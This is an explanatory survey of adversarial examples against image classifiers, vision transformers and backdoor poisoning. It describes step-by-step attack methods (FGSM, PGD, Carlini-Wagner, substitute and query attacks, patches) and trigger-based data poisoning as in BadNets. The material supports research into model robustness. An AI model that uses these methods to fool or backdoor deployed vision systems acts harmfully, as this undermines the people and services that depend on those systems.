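# Adversarial Examples, Their Defences and the Robustness of Vision Transformers

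## What adversarial examples, vision transformers and backdoors are

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the colours of a panda photograph by an amount too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labelled the result a gibbon.

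GoogLeNet is a convolutional network (CNN), an image model that applies small learned filters across the picture. CNNs still dominated computer vision in 2020, when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into squares and relates them to one another. With enough training data, ViT matched or beat the best CNNs. The two designs process pixels so differently that one might well be harder to fool than the other. Attackers who can tamper with the training data, and not just the input, can also plant a backdoor, a rule that stays inactive in the finished model until a chosen pattern appears in the picture.

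### Pixels in, scores out

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). An image classifier is a function f that takes this list and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes, so a model for it turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000 scores.

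A model's weights are the millions of adjustable numbers between its input and its output, and training has to set them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes training as a search for the weights that minimise the total loss over all training examples. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, so it is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Nobody can solve the search exactly for a large network, so the training program lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of pictures, it computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

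The same calculus also runs in the attacker's favour. Hold the weights still, take the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the result shows which way to push each colour value so that the loss goes up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two sides into one formula: the attacker picks the change to the input that maximises the loss, and the trainer picks the weights that minimise the loss after the attacker has moved. (Adversarial training, the defence that follows from this, trains the model on adversarial examples generated afresh during training.)

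### How small is small?

Call the original picture x, its correct label y and the attacker's change δ, a list of 150,528 numbers to add to the pixel values. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, count δ as a successful perturbation when the top-scoring class for the altered picture is wrong and δ stays within an allowed set. In the usual shorthand:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

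The number ε is the perturbation budget. Without it the definition would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The budget is a fairly crude proxy for whether a person would still give the picture the same label. Some papers, but not all, also require that the model classified x correctly to begin with.

The double bars mean a norm, a way of measuring the size of δ. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe the usual choices. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It stays small when many values move slightly and grows quickly when a few move a lot. (There is also ℓ0, which counts how many values changed at all.)

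The most common ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. On the original scale, the attacker may change every value in the picture at once, each by at most 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0.

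An ℓ2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Croce and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 3,072 values. An attacker could use the full budget to move one value by half its range (about 127 steps), or to move every value by a little over 2 steps. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, so resistance to one kind of attack does not establish resistance to the other.

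Budgets also vary between datasets, and even the pixel scale can differ, so an ε is hard to interpret without its norm, dataset and scale. The RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks models by their resistance to attack, uses a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but 4/255 on ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues give ε = 0.007 for the panda and equate it with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixels. That bit would be about 0.004 on a 0-to-1 scale, so their scale is evidently wider.

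*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. At this budget, even simple detectors almost perfectly identify images altered by AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. That matters if an attacker has to get past a detector, but less if the budget is a stress test, and AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but points out that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, even though resisting those changes does not imply resisting such an attacker.

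For a given budget, two scores describe a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for very small networks, which in practice rules it out for large ones. Researchers instead report the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a model's true robust accuracy is 47%, a weak attack might leave 80% of the pictures correctly classified and a stronger one 50%, and researchers would report either figure as "robust accuracy".

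### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

Carlini and colleagues say that every defence should come with a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could edit the model's weights.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes attacks by their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label that the attacker chose. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted attack is never easier at the same budget. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware author wants the detector to label malware as harmless, and gains nothing if it labels harmless software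 as malware.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't, and must either query the model and observe its outputs (full scores in some studies, only the final label in others) or attack a substitute model. Attacking a substitute relies on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made against one model often fools another. Real attackers seldom have the weights, but researchers still test with white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true. For the same reason, they call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

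*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes what an attacker knows from what the attacker can change. An attacker may be able to read the training data without being able to alter it, or alter a little of it without seeing the rest. The paper also remarks that research often treats each power as either present or absent. Actual attackers presumably have each to some degree.

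The official taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Adversarial examples are test-time attacks, in which the attacker alters only the model's input, after training has ended and the weights are fixed. Poisoning is a training-time attack.

### How a CNN reads a picture

The first layer of the traffic-sign network in *BadNets* has 96 filters, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The network places a filter over a 7×7 square of the picture, multiplies each colour value by the matching weight, and adds up the products to get one number. It then slides the filter two pixels along and repeats this. On a 224×224 picture, each filter produces a grid of 112 × 112 numbers, which maps where a feature such as an edge or a spot of colour appears. Each later layer runs its own filters over the previous layer's maps, so numbers in deeper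 layers depend on larger regions of the picture. The last layers turn the final maps into class scores.

This design builds in two assumptions. The first is locality, which means that neighbouring pixels are related. The second is translation equivariance, which means that when an object moves across the picture, the filter's response moves with it, because the same weights apply everywhere.

### How a ViT reads the same picture

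Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed most of that. Their ViT-B/16 (the "Base" size, with 86 million weights and squares of 16×16 pixels) works as follows.

1. It cuts the 224×224 picture into 14 rows of 14 squares, which makes 196 image patches. In general a picture of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² image patches of side P.
2. Each image patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned matrix, the same for all of them, turns these into a vector of length 768. (That the two lengths agree is a coincidence of this size. The "Large" model uses 1,024.)
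3. To each vector the model adds a learned position embedding, a second vector that belongs to that place in the sequence. Without this, the later steps would have no way to tell the top left corner from the middle.
4. It puts one extra learned vector at the front, the classification token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. Now there are 197 vectors.
5. Twelve layers of self-attention follow, each with a small ordinary network that processes every vector separately.
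6. A final layer reads only the classification token's vector and returns the class scores.

Self-attention is the step that mixes information between image patches. From each vector the model computes three shorter ones: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update vector i, it compares i's query with every key and converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1:

A(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √D )

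Here D is the length of the queries and keys. The softmax function takes the exponential of each entry and divides it by their sum, so a better match gets a larger share. The new vector i is the average of all the values v(j), weighted by A(i, j). Each layer of ViT-B/16 has 12 "heads" that do this in parallel, with D = 64. Each head computes a table of 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights that differs for every picture, whereas a CNN's filters use the same weights for all pictures.

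Changing one pixel affects at most 16 of the 12,544 positions on each map in the first layer of the CNN above. In the ViT, it alters one image patch's vector, and the first self-attention layer can carry the change to all the others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of trained models attend to most of the image, while others stay local. This global mixing could dilute a small disturbance or spread it, and the architecture alone doesn't determine which. An attacker can compute gradients from the scores back to the pixels in both kinds of network, so the same attacks run on both.

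A ViT has fewer built-in assumptions than a CNN, so it has more to learn from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet alone, their CNNs did better than their ViTs, and the ViTs overtook them only with larger collections of 14 million to 300 million pictures. The researchers also pre-trained at 224×224 but usually fine-tuned (continued training on the final task) at 384×384, which gives 576 image patches instead of 196. So a ViT and a CNN downloaded from the internet may well differ in training data and resolution as well as in design, which complicates a fair comparison.

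### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means altering a model's training data to change what it learns. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which its owner will probably notice. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, where the model learns to give the attacker's answer when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, but otherwise behaves normally.

Gu and colleagues give a simple example using MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. The bottom right corner of these pictures is always dark. They copied some of the training pictures, made one pixel in that corner bright, and gave the copies a wrong label. For example, a 1 with the bright pixel was labelled "5". They then trained an ordinary CNN on the original and altered pictures together, and repeated this for all 90 pairs of true and false labels. On clean test pictures, the error rate was at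 most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean pictures. On pictures with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines two numbers that describe such an attack. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set, so 600 pictures out of 60,000 make 1%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test pictures that receive the attacker's label, which in the digit experiment was at least 99.91% for every pair. The ASR also depends on which test pictures a study counts. If they include some that already belong to the target class, a ten-class model with no backdoor would score around 10%.

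In the digit example the labels are false, so a person looking through the data could spot a 1 labelled "5". Abbasi and colleagues also describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the images and leaves their correct labels in place.

The maker of adversarial examples attacks a model that somebody else trained honestly, normally by computing a fresh δ for each picture within the budget ε. This requires the model's weights, the ability to query it, or a good substitute model. A backdoor attacker instead changes the model itself through its training data, and afterwards needs no gradients, only the means to put the trigger into a picture. The trigger also doesn't have to stay within a budget such as 8/255. In another experiment by Gu and colleagues, it was a plainly visible yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign. However, NIST describes backdoors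 as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though it adds that an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one.

Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models, and expect backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs were fixed. Backdoors rely on a classifier's normal function, which is to recognise particular features of a picture and act on them.

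### Kinds of evidence

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates mean something only under a stated threat model and that one cannot compare them directly across threat models. A 99% ASR for a backdoor and a 99% success rate for adversarial examples measure different risks. The same caution applies to methods, because the studies in this field reach their conclusions in quite different ways:

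- Attacks that succeed. An adversarial example within the budget is its own proof, and anyone with the model can check it. It shows that a weakness exists, though not how often a real attacker would find it.
- Defences that researchers test by attacking them. Here a failed attack is weak evidence, because the attack may simply have been a poor one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal": the defender has to show that no attack works.
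- Benchmarks, which run the same attacks at the same budget on many models. This makes the numbers comparable, but they remain upper bounds, and RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence (randomised ones, for instance) because its standard attacks can't measure them reliably.
- Theory and proof. A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the prediction provably does not change. Certificates give lower bounds on robust accuracy, often far below the true figure.
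- Comparisons of published models, which take existing ViTs and CNNs and attack both. They are cheap and cover many models, and they inherit every difference in data, size and training.
- Controlled experiments, in which researchers train the models themselves and hold as much as possible equal. These can isolate the effect of the architecture or of the poisoned data, usually for fewer and smaller models.
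- Observation of deployed systems. Only this kind shows what attackers actually do, and it misses the attacks that nobody noticed.

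## Finding adversarial examples by optimisation

### Spam filters and PDF malware

An attacker can find an adversarial example by optimisation, searching the allowed changes to an input for one that makes the model wrong. Researchers attacked spam filters this way about a decade before they attacked deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field from 2004 and criticises the many papers that date it from 2014.

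In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) computed the lowest-cost way to get a spam email past a naive Bayes filter. The filter scores each feature of an email by the logarithm of how much more likely that feature is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Each edit the spammer can make, such as adding an innocent word, has a cost and lowers the total by a known amount. The spammer looks for the edits with the lowest total cost that bring the message under the threshold. This problem is NP-hard, but rounding the scores makes it manageable. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the whole filter.

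Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients instead in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which dates from 2013 but was posted later. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing a keyword could break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a fixed number. Within that limit, the attack followed the gradient of the detector's score towards "legitimate". Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always evaded a linear detector.

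The attack at first had much less success against neural networks, because the network's score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the file towards regions where legitimate files are common. This gave the search a direction to follow, and the attack evaded the same kind of network far more often, so its earlier failure was little evidence that these networks were robust.

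### The first search on deep image classifiers

In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem for pictures. Given a picture x and a wrong label t, find the change δ that solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The last condition (the "box") keeps the result a valid image. There is no budget ε here because the search is meant to find the size of the change.

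A label jumps from one class to another and gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a loss that falls as the model moves towards t:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), within the box.

The constant c sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. If it is very high, the best solution is to leave the picture alone, and if it is very low, the label changes but so does much of the picture. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" searched over c and solved the problem each time with L-BFGS, a standard minimisation routine that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. Since a neural network's loss has many local minima, the solution is approximate, and an adversarial example closer to the original picture may exist.

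The search found an adversarial example for every picture tried, in every network studied. On AlexNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, it altered assorted photographs so that the network classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.0065. A typical value therefore moved by less than 2 steps out of 255.

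They then compared adversarial changes with random ones on MNIST digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the target network's accuracy to zero. This is partly built in, because the search continued until the label changed, but the changes needed were surprisingly small. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as strong, made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet accuracy was still 51%. Tests with random noise alone would have made these networks seem very robust.

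Szegedy and colleagues also tested each network on the examples made for the others. The table gives the error rates on MNIST. The first three models are linear and differ in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The next two have two hidden layers, and the last classifies the output of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input.

| Input | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder | Distortion |
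|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |
| Made for linear, weak | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Made for linear, medium | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Made for linear, strong | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| Made for 100-100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
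| Made for 200-200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Made for autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |

Some of these figures overstate how well the examples transfer. Examples made for the 100-100 network gave the strongly decayed linear model an error rate of 21.1%, but that model already got 21.2% of the unaltered digits wrong, so the examples did not transfer. Most of the high error rates come from examples made for the two linear models that needed the largest changes. Still, examples made for the 200-200 network fooled the 100-100 network 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled it.

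To test whether the networks shared a weakness only because they had trained on the same digits, Szegedy and colleagues split the training set in half and trained a network on each half. Examples made for one network produced an error rate of 5.9% on the other, against 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between networks that share no training pictures, but how often they do depends heavily on the size of the change.

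### One step: the fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS computes many gradients per image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes only one because it treats the network as linear near the input x.

Take a model that really is linear, with score s(x) = w·x + b and one weight per pixel value. A change δ shifts the score by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

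To raise the score as much as an ℓ∞ budget allows, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so δ = ε·sign(w). Every term is then positive, and the score rises by ε·n·m, where m is the average size of a weight.

Suppose a linear model scores a picture with 150,528 values, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Changing every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class, this takes a probability of 95% to about 5%. If the signs of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. On a 28×28 grey digit, with weights of the same size and the same ε, even the best attack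 would shift the score by only 0.03.

A deep network has no single w, but its loss has a gradient at x, and for small changes L(x + δ, y) is roughly L(x, y) + δ·∇L(x, y). The same argument then gives FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y)).

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it. Researchers disagree about how far linearity explains the weakness of deep networks.

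For a linear model with two classes, FGSM is exact: no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell a handwritten 3 from a 7, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A quarter of the pixel range is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily. At the same ε, a nonlinear maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made against it, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

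A deep network is only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures against Inception v3, another CNN. The smallest budgets, starting at ε = 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, halved its accuracy. Raising ε to 32 barely lowered it further. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

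### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. They moved each value by 1 step out of 255 at a time, which for ε = 8 meant ten iterations. The version now in general use is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues start from a random point:

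1. Pick a random picture x⁰ within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current picture.
3. Move every value by a small α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the budget. For ℓ∞ this means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. For ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole change to length ε. Also clip to the valid pixel range.
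5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say 20 times.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the attack as a success if any run changes the label.

For ℓ∞, steps 2 to 4 amount to

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α·sign(∇L(xᵏ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. Take a red value of 120 with ε = 8 and α = 2, and suppose the random start puts it at 117. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would make it 129, and the projection puts it back to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, because other pixels have moved in the meantime, the value turns round. FGSM has no such chance to correct itself.

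A model's measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST model with ε = 0.3. It kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

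Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on the gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The result is decent evidence for the networks they examined, but little evidence about networks whose gradients are flat or misleading, as those of the PDF detectors were.

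The choice of loss also turns out to matter. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), compared variants of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a budget of 8/255, they measured:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
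|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy loss | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Untargeted, logit-ratio loss | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Their untargeted hybrid | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted, several wrong labels in turn | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Logits are the raw class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit-ratio loss compares the correct class's logit with the highest wrong one and divides by the spread of the top logits, so scaling up all of a network's scores doesn't weaken the attack. The hybrid starts the search with one loss and finishes it with another. It is nearly as strong as the targeted attack and takes about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same kind of network scored 44.06% under cross-entropy and 38.81% under the targeted attack. A gap of five points can easily exceed the difference between two defences being compared.

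### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD asks whether an adversarial example exists inside a given budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the earlier problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ),

g(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ over all classes i other than t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

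where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. Say the logits are 9 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 2 for the target, "truck". Then g is 9 − 2 = 7, and the search has to close that gap. With κ = 0, g stops falling as soon as "truck" draws level, and from then on the search only shrinks the change. With κ = 5 it continues until "truck" leads by 5. A larger κ therefore gives a more confident error at the price of a larger change.

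Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but clipping them can leave the search stuck on a flat spot. Carlini and Wagner instead write each value of the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimise over w. They use binary search to find the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds. Their experiments used 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps for each, compared with a single step for FGSM, but no attack took more than a few minutes. They then rounded the pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, which matters because the changes to the picture can be about as small as the rounding error.

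Carlini and Wagner chose this objective after trying seven versions of g on MNIST. Two of them used the formula above (with κ = 0), one on logits and the other on probabilities. With randomly chosen targets, the logit version succeeded on 100% of pictures and the probability version on 44%. The softmax causes this gap because it squeezes a large difference in logits into probabilities very close to 0 and 1, where the gradient nearly vanishes. On ImageNet, with random targets and the change measured in ℓ∞, FGSM reached the target 2% of the time, its iterative version 99%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack 100%. The average change was 0.006 of the pixel range for Carlini-Wagner and 0.01 for the iterative method.

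Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner achieved a 100% success rate against it. The distilled networks had such large logits that the gradients of the usual loss rounded to zero.

A general attack can fail for a reason specific to one design. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) studies a CNN with a layer built on tropical arithmetic, which replaces addition with taking a maximum. Such networks had shown improved resistance to the standard Carlini-Wagner attack. The paper explains why and proposes a version of the attack designed for that layer.

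### Attacking a substitute

An attacker without the target's weights can run PGD on a substitute model instead, but needs either an existing model for the same task or the data to train one. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled by the target detector, and evaded the target nearly as often as they did with full knowledge of it.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues had the target generate most of the training labels:

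1. Collect a small set of inputs and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute on those labels.
3. Shift each input slightly in the direction in which the substitute's answer changes fastest. This yields new inputs near the substitute's class boundaries.
4. Ask the target to label the new inputs, add them to the set, and train again.
5. After a few rounds, attack the substitute with FGSM or a similar method, and send the results to the target.

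Only the substitute model has to be differentiable, so the target can be a decision tree or anything else that returns labels. After 800 queries, the attack succeeded 96.19% of the time against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% of the time against one hosted by Google. These figures are for the services of ten years ago and don't apply to current ones.

The set of inputs doubles in every round, so n initial inputs and ρ rounds require n·2^ρ queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduces this number by doubling the set for only σ rounds and then adding a fixed number κ of randomly chosen inputs per round (this κ is unrelated to the one above). The total becomes n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ). With n = 100, ρ = 9, σ = 3 and κ = 400, that is 3,200 queries instead of 51,200.

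Targeted attacks transfer much less readily. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested large ImageNet models and found that untargeted examples transferred easily. But if an image of a dog, for example, was altered to make one model label it "truck", a second model almost never gave it that label, even if it misclassified the image. They then attacked several substitutes at once, with a single δ that had to work on all of them. A large share of the resulting targeted examples transferred with their target labels, and the method also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose model they could not see. This is probably because a change that works on several different models relies less on the quirks of any one.

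Later attacks build on this. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combines four substitutes and smooths the gradients over neighbouring pixels, so that the change depends less on exact positions. Its examples fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average, although all four substitutes were undefended CNNs. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) does not assume that the attacker knows what kind of pictures the target handles, and uses only ImageNet models to make the changes. Several substitutes again worked better than one, but the results varied between targets. With each pixel value changed by at most 10 out of 255, a classifier of aircraft types kept 36.87% accuracy and a classifier of house numbers kept 85.85%.

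A failed transfer attack is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed white-box attack, because the result can depend on the choice of substitute model. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 50.0% under seven steps of white-box PGD. The same attack computed on an independently trained copy reduced the original's accuracy to 64.2% when the copy was also adversarially trained, but only to 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training. A strong white-box attack also does not necessarily transfer well. With access to the model's weights, an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss was about as strong as PGD (46.8% accuracy against 45.8% for 20-step PGD), but when computed on the adversarially trained copy, it reduced the original's accuracy only to 78.7%.

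### Attacking by query

An attacker who can make enough queries does not need a substitute model. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sorts attacks on malware detectors by whether the attacker sees gradients, a score, or only the verdict "malicious" or "benign". Attacks on image classifiers can be divided the same way.

A score-based attacker sees the model's probabilities or logits and can estimate the gradient from them. The direct way is to query the model with one pixel value raised by a small h, query it again with that value lowered by h, and divide the difference in loss by 2h. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for one gradient of a 224×224 colour picture, and PGD would need a fresh gradient at every step. Practical attacks therefore change many values at once. One approach queries x + hu and x − hu for a random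 direction u, multiplies u by the measured slope, and averages over perhaps 50 such directions. The estimate is noisy, but it takes only 100 queries. Another approach doesn't estimate the gradient. It proposes random changes within the budget and keeps each one that lowers the score of the correct class.

A decision-based attacker sees only the final label. Small changes to the original picture usually leave the label as it was, so the attacker begins at the other end, with a picture that the model already labels wrongly:

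1. Mix this picture with the original in varying proportions, and find by bisection the point at which the label flips. Ten queries narrow that point down to about a thousandth of the distance.
2. At that point, try small random changes and note which ones give the wrong label. Their average indicates which way the boundary between the labels faces.
3. Step in that direction, further into the wrong label's territory, then bisect back towards the original.
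4. Repeat. The altered picture comes to resemble the original more and more while its label stays wrong.

The attacker's first query already yields an adversarial image, but the change is very conspicuous, and further queries shrink it. A reported success rate therefore means little without the perturbation budget and the number of queries. A model that resists an attack of 1,000 queries at ε = 8/255 may fail against one of 20,000. Limiting or charging for queries makes a service harder to attack but does not make its model more robust. The attacker can also combine methods, using a substitute model to estimate the direction of the change and queries only to correct that estimate.

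Biggio and Roli point out that all of these attackers know something about their target. Someone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals, and can collect similar pictures. Biggio and Roli therefore treat "black-box" as partial knowledge.

### One change for many pictures

The attacks above compute a new δ for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ, still within a budget, that makes the model wrong on most pictures to which the attacker adds it. To find one, the attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of pictures, then tests δ on pictures outside the collection. The attacker needs the model's weights, or a substitute model, only while computing δ. Afterwards the attacker adds the same δ to each new input, which suits a live video stream, where there may be no time to optimise. Because one δ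 must work on most pictures, the requirement is stricter than for a single picture, so a model that resists universal perturbations at some ε may still fail against ordinary PGD at the same ε.

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels in one region by any amount, rather than within a small budget, but must leave the rest of the picture alone. A square of 50×50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224×224 picture. During the search, the attacker pastes the square into many pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, and maximises the average score of the target label, so that the finished patch works almost anywhere. The patch is plainly visible, and robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 does not measure resistance to it. The attacker can also print the patch and put it in front of a camera, without access to the image file.

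## Defences tested by trying to break them

A defence can make an attack fail by removing the adversarial examples near a picture, or by stopping the attacker's search from finding them. Many published defences turned out to do only the latter, leaving the examples in place.

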